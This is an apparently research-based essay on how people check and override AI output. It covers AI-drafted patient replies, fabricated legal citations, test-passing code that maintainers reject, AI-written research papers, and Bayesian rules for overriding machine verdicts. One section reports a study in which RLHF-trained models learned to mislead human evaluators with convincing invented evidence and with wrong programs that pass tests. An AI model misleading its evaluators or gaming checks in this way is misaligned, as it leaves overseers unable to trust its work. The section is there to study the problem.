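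Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, and easy checking is clearly not enough by itself. The Greek teachers could check the proposed grade in seconds but still left much of the error uncorrected. Marks that are easy to check also don't help a reader find a cancer the AI failed to mark, because the reader must still search the whole image.

The studies also cover different cases. MASAI and the colonoscopy trials measured results across all patients, and an AI that is usually right can improve those results even if people rarely catch its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues, Qazi and colleagues and the teacher experiment tested what happens when the advice is wrong. MASAI is good evidence for using AI in breast screening, but it doesn't show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's errors.

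It probably also matters whether experts record their own answer before seeing a recommendation. Dong and colleagues' participants missed more than half of the planted errors, but few of those errors affected their final ratings because each participant had already recorded a rating. The radiologists and teachers who saw a suggestion from the start had not recorded an answer first. To separate the effects of order and task, researchers would need to give similar experts the same recommendations and have only some of the experts commit to an answer first.

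## Checking and revising an AI draft

A recommended diagnosis is a single claim, but even a short letter contains many. Suppose a letter contains 20 claims, each independently 98% likely to be right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A reviewer who handles ten such letters should expect about three to contain at least one error.

A reviewer who checks every claim in an AI draft can still miss an important omission. The reviewer can look up a doubtful sentence, but has to work out independently that a warning or a deadline is missing.

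A draft's clarity and kindness are not evidence that it is accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues that compared ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5, now an old model, with ten by physicians. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Twenty replies are too few to rule out a modest difference in accuracy.

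### Kinds of error in a draft

The table uses the housing office's letter about unpaid rent as its example.

| Error | Example | Check that exposes it | Knowledge the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | The letter gives the wrong sum | Compare every name, date and sum with the original record | Where the record is, and whether it is up to date |
| Invented source | The letter cites a ruling that doesn't exist | Find the ruling and read the relevant passage | How to search for rulings, and enough law to understand them |
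| Omission | The letter doesn't mention the tenant's right to appeal | List what the letter must contain, then look for each item | Housing law and the tenant's circumstances |
| Wrong emphasis | The deadline comes after a page about the tenancy agreement | Ask what a tenant would do after one quick reading | Which point matters most to the tenant |
| Unsound reasoning | Two late payments "prove" that the tenant won't pay | Ask whether the evidence could be true and the conclusion false | What counts as good evidence in the field |
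| Unsuited to the reader | The letter is full of legal terms | Read it as the tenant would, or ask somebody in a similar position to read it | Who the tenant is and what they already know |

The first check is mostly clerical, and also works for figures that an AI system has extracted from documents. The check for omissions probably works best if the reviewer lists what the letter should contain before reading the draft, because reading a complete-looking letter can influence the reviewer's view of what belongs in it. This is an inference from the teaching-video study, in which people who had first recorded their own ratings rarely moved them towards a planted error.

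Drafting tools may also differ most in what they omit. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafted replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients. Drafts from two language models managed by the institution scored better than drafts from Epic, a health records software supplier. The differences were largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness. A hospital that compares tools only by counting false statements could therefore miss much of the difference between them.

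### Revising a reply to a patient

Suppose a 70-year-old woman writes to her physician through the clinic's website. She slipped in her kitchen two days ago and hit her head. She has had a headache ever since and wants to know what she can take for it. Her record shows that she takes apixaban, a drug that makes blood clot less easily. An AI system drafts this reply:

> I'm sorry to hear about your fall. Headaches are common after a bump on the head and usually settle within a few days. None of your regular medicines interacts with ibuprofen, so you can take 400 mg up to three times a day with food. Rest, drink plenty of water, and let us know if you are no better in a week.

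The draft's statement about the patient's medicines is false because ibuprofen and apixaban together increase the risk of bleeding. The physician can find this error by comparing the statement with the patient's list of medicines.

The omission is more dangerous. Apixaban makes bleeding inside the skull more likely after a blow to the head, and a lasting headache can be a symptom of that bleeding. She needs urgent assessment in hospital, but if she follows the draft she will stay at home for a week.

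A hurried physician might replace ibuprofen with paracetamol, which is safer with apixaban, and send the rest unchanged. The patient would still stay at home, even though the reply would contain no obvious false statement and the clinic's records would show that a physician had corrected it.

A careful physician reads the patient's message and her list of medicines first, and decides what she needs to do today. Little of the draft survives:

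> I'm sorry to hear about your fall. Please go to the emergency department now. You take apixaban, which makes bleeding more likely, and a headache after a blow to the head can be a sign of bleeding inside the skull. Ask somebody to take you rather than driving yourself. Call an ambulance if you become drowsy or confused, vomit, have a seizure, or feel weak on one side. Please don't take ibuprofen, because it adds to the risk of bleeding.

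The instruction now comes before the explanation, in case she reads only the first lines. The physician should also phone her, because she may not see a written reply for hours.

### Physicians and planted errors

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, most physicians failed to remove errors from AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers examined whether the physicians edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

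According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not deal adequately with the errors. If that range applies to each of the four errors, the physicians missed 65% to 75% of them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. This would be expected from the miss rate alone, because a physician who misses 70% of errors has less than a 1% chance of catching all four.

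The miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors. The physicians didn't know these patients, whereas the woman's own physician might remember prescribing apixaban. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, which could have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be with a better tool. The miss rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes the physicians would make writing the replies themselves.

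### Citations that nobody looked up

A reviewer can find some errors without medical or legal judgement. Anyone with access to a legal database can usually check in a few minutes whether a court ruling exists, but lawyers keep filing documents that cite invented rulings.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had grown to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. These totals can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. They also exclude fabrications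 that no court noticed.

In early May 2026, 28 of the 50 most recent entries on Charlotin's list were about people representing themselves and 18 were about lawyers. Forty-two of the 50 involved fabricated material, usually a court ruling. Twenty-one involved a false quotation or a misrepresented source, often alongside a fabrication.

A reviewer can catch a fabricated ruling by searching for its name. If the ruling is real but the draft misrepresents it, the search will still find it, so the reviewer has to read the ruling and judge whether it supports the argument. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher, notes that Charlotin also records citations of real cases that a later court has overturned. To catch those, the reviewer has to look up the case's later history.

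One entry concerns *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of the US state of Georgia decided on 5 May 2026. The case involved two fabricated and two misrepresented rulings, and Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as users of the material. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before that court and 12 hours of legal education. The court also cancelled the trial judge's order and sent the case back. At least two trained lawyers had apparently missed the false citations, though either could have looked them up.

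Readers have little reason to look up a citation they don't suspect, so a law office should check every one before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement matters because it covers real rulings that the draft misrepresents.

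Output from specialist legal research tools still needs checking. These tools search for real documents before writing an answer, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Current versions may do better, but three of the 18 recent entries about lawyers on Charlotin's list name a commercial legal research product.

### Code that passed its tests

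Software developers can automate part of their checking with tests, which are small programs that show whether the code produces the expected results. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much such tests leave for a human reviewer to find. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public software projects with tests that mark each proposed fix as right or wrong.

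METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects, where maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written each one. The AI models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (2025). After adjusting for the maintainers' own strictness, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

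METR adjusted the AI's approval rates because the maintainers also turned down human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They reviewed 47 of these fixes and approved only 68%. METR divided the AI's approval rates by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%. Without this step, METR would have counted ordinary disagreements between maintainers as AI errors.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke another part of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. These working fixes resemble the drafts that don't suit their readers, because other developers will have to understand and change the code later. Tests rarely detect such faults, which matters more as the amount of AI-written code grows.

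The comparison isn't entirely fair to the AI models, because each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after the maintainer's comments. METR says better instructions could probably solve many of the problems, and newer models may also do better. But the comparison also favoured the models in one way, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally expect a developer to supply.

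### Papers graded by researchers who had studied the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose reviewers with unusually deep knowledge. They found two teams that had each spent months on a still-unpublished paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 in model credit, and computing power for experiments. An expert from each team then graded the agent's paper.

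One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, and both grades meant rejection. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. The worst errors were in the reasoning. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When those failed, it concluded that no such method would work. The expert called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A reviewer who checked only the figures would have missed the error, because the figures were sound.

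Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' papers. They often identified the flaws that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their methods. Finding an error therefore isn't enough if the reviewer can't tell that it undermines the whole paper. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might reject everything, since they had no good paper to test it on.

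Two papers are a small sample. The experts also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Reviewers who didn't know this would have avoided those biases, but such reviewers often disagree with each other. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Whether training makes errors harder to see

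Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training could reward such answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now well out of date. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and they trained two versions of it on predicted human ratings. The other wrote short programs, and they rewarded it for passing two simple tests, as a stand-in for human approval.

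The researchers then asked 35 people with reading experience and ten students with programming experience to judge the outputs. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
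| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely increased the number of correct outputs. Afterward, the first model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The second model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which those programs often passed. One passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

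In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that an unrealistic set-up caused much of this effect. The training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that predicted ratings was not given the passages. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to sound convincing.

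Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the questions with general ratings, using full passages, a newer model and several smaller corrections. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and higher predicted ratings no longer came with fewer correct answers. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved, but it still didn't fall as predicted ratings rose. The original result therefore seems fragile. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters often have limited information too.

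The new experiment involved no human evaluators and covered only one of the three settings. The finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from the models Wen and colleagues had trained still stands, but the experiment casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that commercial systems trained on users' reactions have already behaved this way. Because a draft can pass the quickest checks and still be wrong, it helps reviewers to vary their checks and include slower ones.

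### When checking costs more than writing

A draft saves time only if the reviewer can check and correct it faster than they could write the piece themselves. Let *w* be the time needed to write a reply from scratch, *r* the time needed to check a draft, *d* the time needed to correct a usable draft, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. The reviewer checks every draft, corrects the usable ones and replaces the rest, so the average time is:

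*r* + *pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*

Suppose a reviewer checks every AI draft, corrects the usable ones and writes a new reply when a draft is unusable. If checking a draft takes time *r*, correcting a usable one takes *d*, writing a reply from scratch takes *w*, and a proportion *p* of drafts are usable, the average time per reply is *r* + *pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*. This is less than *w* only when *r* is less than *p*(*w* − *d*). For example, if a reply takes five minutes to write and a usable draft takes one minute to correct, drafting saves time when each check takes less than 3 minutes 12 seconds, provided four drafts in five are usable. If only one in five is usable, the limit is 48 seconds.

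Actual use has been closer to the lower figure. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 healthcare professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved its instructions to the model, so the share may be higher with current tools. The model also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read.

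TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that clinicians replied about 20 seconds faster when they used a draft. If they used one draft in five, spending five seconds reading each of the four unused drafts would cancel that saving. The clinicians also chose when to use a draft, and may have done so for simpler messages that would have taken less time anyway.

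*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world trials rarely used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their burden.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own. Their tool compares AI replies with real ones. This comparison shows how much a physician might need to change but measures time only indirectly.

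METR found that AI tools slowed down open-source developers in early 2025. It suggests that this is slightly less surprising given that code can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer. In its later study, METR asked maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the fix themselves, but its report doesn't compare the two. Comparing them would test more directly whether the drafts were worth having.

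Checking a draft can also be much quicker than writing one and still waste time. The experts who graded the agents' papers had spent months on their own research and needed only days for the grading, but neither paper was usable. They were this quick partly because they had already done the research, so an organisation can't count on quick checks for a question that none of its staff has studied.

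*r* must be the time a proper check takes, which may be longer than reviewers currently spend. In the patient's case, the physician could approve the draft in 15 seconds, but a proper check means reading the patient's message and list of medicines and deciding what she should do. After that, writing "go to the emergency department now" takes very little time. A draft is more useful when it would take long to write and its facts are quick to confirm, as in a routine letter setting out a payment plan the housing officer has already agreed with the tenant.

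## Deciding when to override the machine

A physician who finds ibuprofen recommended in a draft reply to a patient on apixaban can look up the interaction and know that the draft is wrong. Reviewers often have much weaker evidence. An analyst may find an email odd that the agent has classified as harmless, but be unable to say why. Whether to override the agent then depends on how often its "harmless" verdicts are wrong, how reliable the analyst's suspicions are, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

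### The override rule

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the machine's verdict with the reviewer's evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a case is bad divided by the chance that it is harmless, so a 5% chance of being bad means odds of 1 to 19. The prior odds reflect the machine's verdict alone. The likelihood ratio is how often the reviewer's evidence turns up in bad cases divided by how often it turns up in harmless ones. The posterior odds reflect both the verdict and the evidence.

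The reviewer also needs to know what probability of harm is high enough to act on. Let V_m be the value of catching a bad case, V_b the value of correctly passing a harmless one, and *p* the probability of harm after all the evidence. Flagging the case is worth *p* × V_m on average, and passing it is worth (1 − *p*) × V_b. Overriding a "harmless" verdict therefore pays when:

*p* > V_b / (V_b + V_m)

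In Bono's queue from Microsoft's phishing trial, one "harmless" verdict in 20 was wrong, so the prior odds of an error were 1 to 19. Unaided analysts flagged 83% of the planted misses and 35% of the harmless emails, so an analyst's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 83/35, or about 2.4. When an analyst suspects an email that was judged harmless, the posterior odds that the verdict is wrong are therefore 2.4 to 19, a probability of about 11%.

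The trial's four-to-one scoring sets the threshold for overriding at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The analyst's suspicion has more than doubled the chance that the email is malicious, but that chance is still below 20%, so the analyst should accept the machine's verdict.

Counting points leads to the same conclusion. If one of 20 "harmless" verdicts is wrong, an analyst who accepts them all scores 19. An analyst who acts on every suspicion averages 15.7 points, 3.3 for the attack and 12.4 for the harmless emails. Acting on every suspicion scores higher than deferring only if the analyst's false alarm rate falls below about 17%, half the rate in the trial, and the analyst still catches 83% of attacks.

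The answer also depends on the costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, express the same threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. In their example, a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9%. The analyst's 11% would then justify an override. The break-even ratio is about 8 to 1, so analysts can't apply the rule until their organisation has told them roughly how bad a missed attack is. (Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their threshold only in simulation, without analysts.)

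The clerk should phone the supplier about every request to use a new bank account, even when neither the agent nor the analyst suspects the email. If a fraudulent request would cost the company £20,000 and a call costs £10 in staff time, calling is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.05%. At the trial's rates, an email that the agent has cleared and the analyst finds unsuspicious still has a 1.4% chance of being malicious.

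The prior odds have to come from the queue being reviewed. In the trial, 20% of the emails were attacks, but in Microsoft's sample about 12% were. At that lower rate, if the agent still caught 80% of attacks and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right, only 2.7% of its "harmless" verdicts would be wrong. An analyst's suspicion about an email the agent called harmless would raise the chance of an attack to just 6%.

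### When the reviewer and the machine make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that analysts' errors are independent of the agent's, meaning that analysts are as good at spotting attacks the agent misses as they are at spotting others. Bono built this assumption in by making his planted misses from emails the agent had caught.

If the attacks that deceive the agent are also harder for analysts to spot, an analyst's suspicion is weaker evidence of an attack. If analysts flagged only 50% of these attacks, their suspicion would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 5% to 7%, not 11%. If they flagged 35%, the same rate as for harmless emails, their suspicion would provide no information.

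A reviewer with different information is less likely to share the machine's errors. The accounts clerk knows that Martin usually phones about anything unusual, which the agent can't learn from the email. Suppose she catches 83% of the frauds the agent misses but objects to only 10% of harmless requests. Her objection would then raise the chance of fraud to 30%, high enough to justify overriding the agent under the trial's scoring.

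The weight of an objection also depends on whether the reviewer has already seen the agent's verdict. Analysts who knew that the agent had called an email harmless flagged 54% of the planted misses and 14% of the harmless emails. They objected less often, but each objection was better evidence, raising the chance of an attack to 17%, still just short of the threshold. Their objections already took the agent's verdict into account, so discounting them again because the agent disagreed would count that verdict twice.

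### The broken leg

Some facts are strong enough to outweigh almost any machine's verdict. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula, however accurate it has been for other professors.

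In the rule's terms, the odds that the professor will go out are 9 to 1. If a freshly broken leg is 1,000 times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go out, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1%. The formula may still be sound. It omits broken legs because they are too rare to affect its average accuracy.

A fact justifies overriding the machine, as the broken leg does, when the machine hasn't used it, the reviewer can be confident it is true, and it clearly bears on the outcome. The clerk has such a fact if the supplier's billing office says on the phone that it hasn't changed banks. A physician who lowers a patient's predicted chance of recovery because she is 85 is counting her age twice if the software has already taken it into account. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, a 2026 paper on legal decisions, gives errors in the data and unusual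 facts about the case as similar grounds for letting people override an algorithm.

The broken-leg example can also mislead, because people are quick to believe they have found such an exception. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber the right ones.

A famous override of a machine was based on less certain evidence than the one in the broken-leg case. On 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

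Petrov had learned to expect a great many missiles in an American first strike, so five made little sense. He also knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed no missiles, though it could only have detected them later in their flight. He said afterwards that he hadn't been certain.

None of these facts was decisive, but together they could have a large likelihood ratio. Suppose a warning of five missiles was 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. An even chance of attack would then fall to about 2%. Whether 2% is low enough to dismiss a warning depends on the consequences, and reporting an attack that wasn't happening could have helped start a nuclear war.

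Petrov's story shows that knowledge of the world and of the tool can justify an override. It can't show how often such overrides are right, because he is famous for having been right. The security staff at Target in Minneapolis, for example, failed to act on a real alarm.

### Judges and bail

To find out whether overrides usually help, researchers need to compare many of them with what would have happened under the machine's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. When deciding whether to release people before trial, the judges could legally consider only the risk that a person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Each judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain.

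Across 37,855 cases, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. A lenient judge sees more misconduct than a strict one because more people are free to commit it, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained people would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from outcomes under judges who released nearly everybody with similar scores.

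The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had flipped a coin. But the remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for people with similar records. They had similar amounts of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

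The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people, although that case had no bearing on the next defendant's risk. These judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but it wasn't the kind of decisive fact that justifies overriding a prediction.

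The judges had little chance to discover one. They generally decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. Judges who could question people or check their circumstances might do better. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the best tenth and give discretion only to them.

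Reviewers may also weigh the consequences of a decision differently from their organisation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that the algorithm recommended.

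Public attention can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference did not noticeably improve their decisions.

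### Managers and hiring tests

Managers also seem to make too many exceptions when they hire. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that used an online test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green (best), yellow or red. Managers could ignore the ratings. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired, and then looked at how long each new worker stayed. Length of stay mattered to these firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days.

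The managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that managers who made many exceptions had worse applicants. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared applicants hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants from the same pool whom the managers first passed over and later hired. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Between greens and the yellows hired ahead of them, the difference was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

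In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that managers were choosing people who worked faster but left sooner. But they couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants who got the job after green ones turned it down. The study also compared managers who chose to make more exceptions with those who chose to make fewer, and didn't randomly take discretion away from anybody.

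### Screeners with faulty risk scores

Overrides worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the machine had a fault and the reviewers had the information to notice its effects. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline staff who decided which calls about suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate, using a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records to help them. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

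After the county introduced the tool in 2016, it discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some inputs, for example by recording zeros where information existed. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those where the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The county opened a case after more than half of the investigations into underestimated calls, compared with 15% of the other investigations. Staff had therefore recognised many of the serious cases despite their misleadingly low scores.

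The reviewers were worse at recognising scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. Perhaps it is easier to notice an alarming fact that the score does not reflect than to notice that nothing in the records supports a high score.

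The staff could still hear the call and look up the original records, so they often had the correct information when the tool didn't. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, but they couldn't test this with the records they had. The study also doesn't show whether the staff were right to depart from scores that the fault hadn't affected. It compared their decisions with the corrected scores, which are only predictions.

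### Physicians and prescribing alerts

Prescribing software warns physicians about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Overriding a warning means dismissing it, so the rule is reversed, and the physician should override when the probability of harm is below the threshold.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts at a large American medical centre. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 92% for alerts about patient allergies to 12% for recommendations about kidney function.

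Physicians' overrides are mostly sound for allergy alerts and mostly unsound for kidney alerts. This may be because a prescriber often knows a decisive fact about an allergy, such as that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, while a kidney alert usually relies on a laboratory result that the prescriber may not have looked at. A hospital that judged its physicians by their overall override rate would treat both kinds of override alike.

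### What happens when people and AI work together

The field studies cover a few occupations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a broader range, combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

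People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was more accurate initially. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows both patterns, using an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. That is better than either achieved alone, so people must have been able to tell, at least some of the time, which birds to leave to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also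 better at judging when to trust themselves.

Results varied widely around this average. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain. Losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although this gain could be due to chance. The average result therefore applies more to warnings and recommendations than to drafts.

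The experiments also predate current language models, a limitation that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, covers far more evidence and finds the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of these results also included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but both estimates are uncertain enough that it may not have grown.

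Most of the earlier experiments gave people little chance to learn when to override the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. With this feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

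### As the machine becomes more accurate

As a machine improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same should override it less often. The table repeats the phishing calculation for better and worse agents, using the trial's scoring and the analysts' rates of 83% and 35%. The last column assumes the analysts still catch 83% of attacks.

| "Harmless" verdicts that are wrong | Chance of attack if an analyst is suspicious | False alarm rate below which overriding pays |
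|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 37% |
| 1 in 20 | 11% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

An ordinary suspicion is just enough to justify overriding the worst of these agents. Almost no analyst could justify overriding the best ones by rereading the email, because the analyst's false alarms would far outnumber the agent's mistakes.

A decisive fact remains useful at much lower machine error rates than a second opinion does. Suppose a supplier is 1,000 times as likely to deny having changed banks when a request to update its bank details is fraudulent as when it is genuine. Even if only one "harmless" verdict in 1,000 is wrong, the denial raises the chance of fraud to about 50%. As the machine improves, reviewers should therefore spend less time reassessing what it has already examined and more time finding out what it couldn't have known.

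This advice assumes that the organisation knows how accurate the machine is on the organisation's own cases. A vendor's accuracy figure may come from easier cases, and a fault like the one in Allegheny County can suddenly make a tool much worse. The prior odds then no longer apply, but reviewers who have learned to defer to the tool will keep doing so.

### Deference or discretion

The bail and hiring studies are the best evidence for deference, because they measured real decisions and their outcomes. Other research also supports it. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which risk scores made people's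 predictions more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's.

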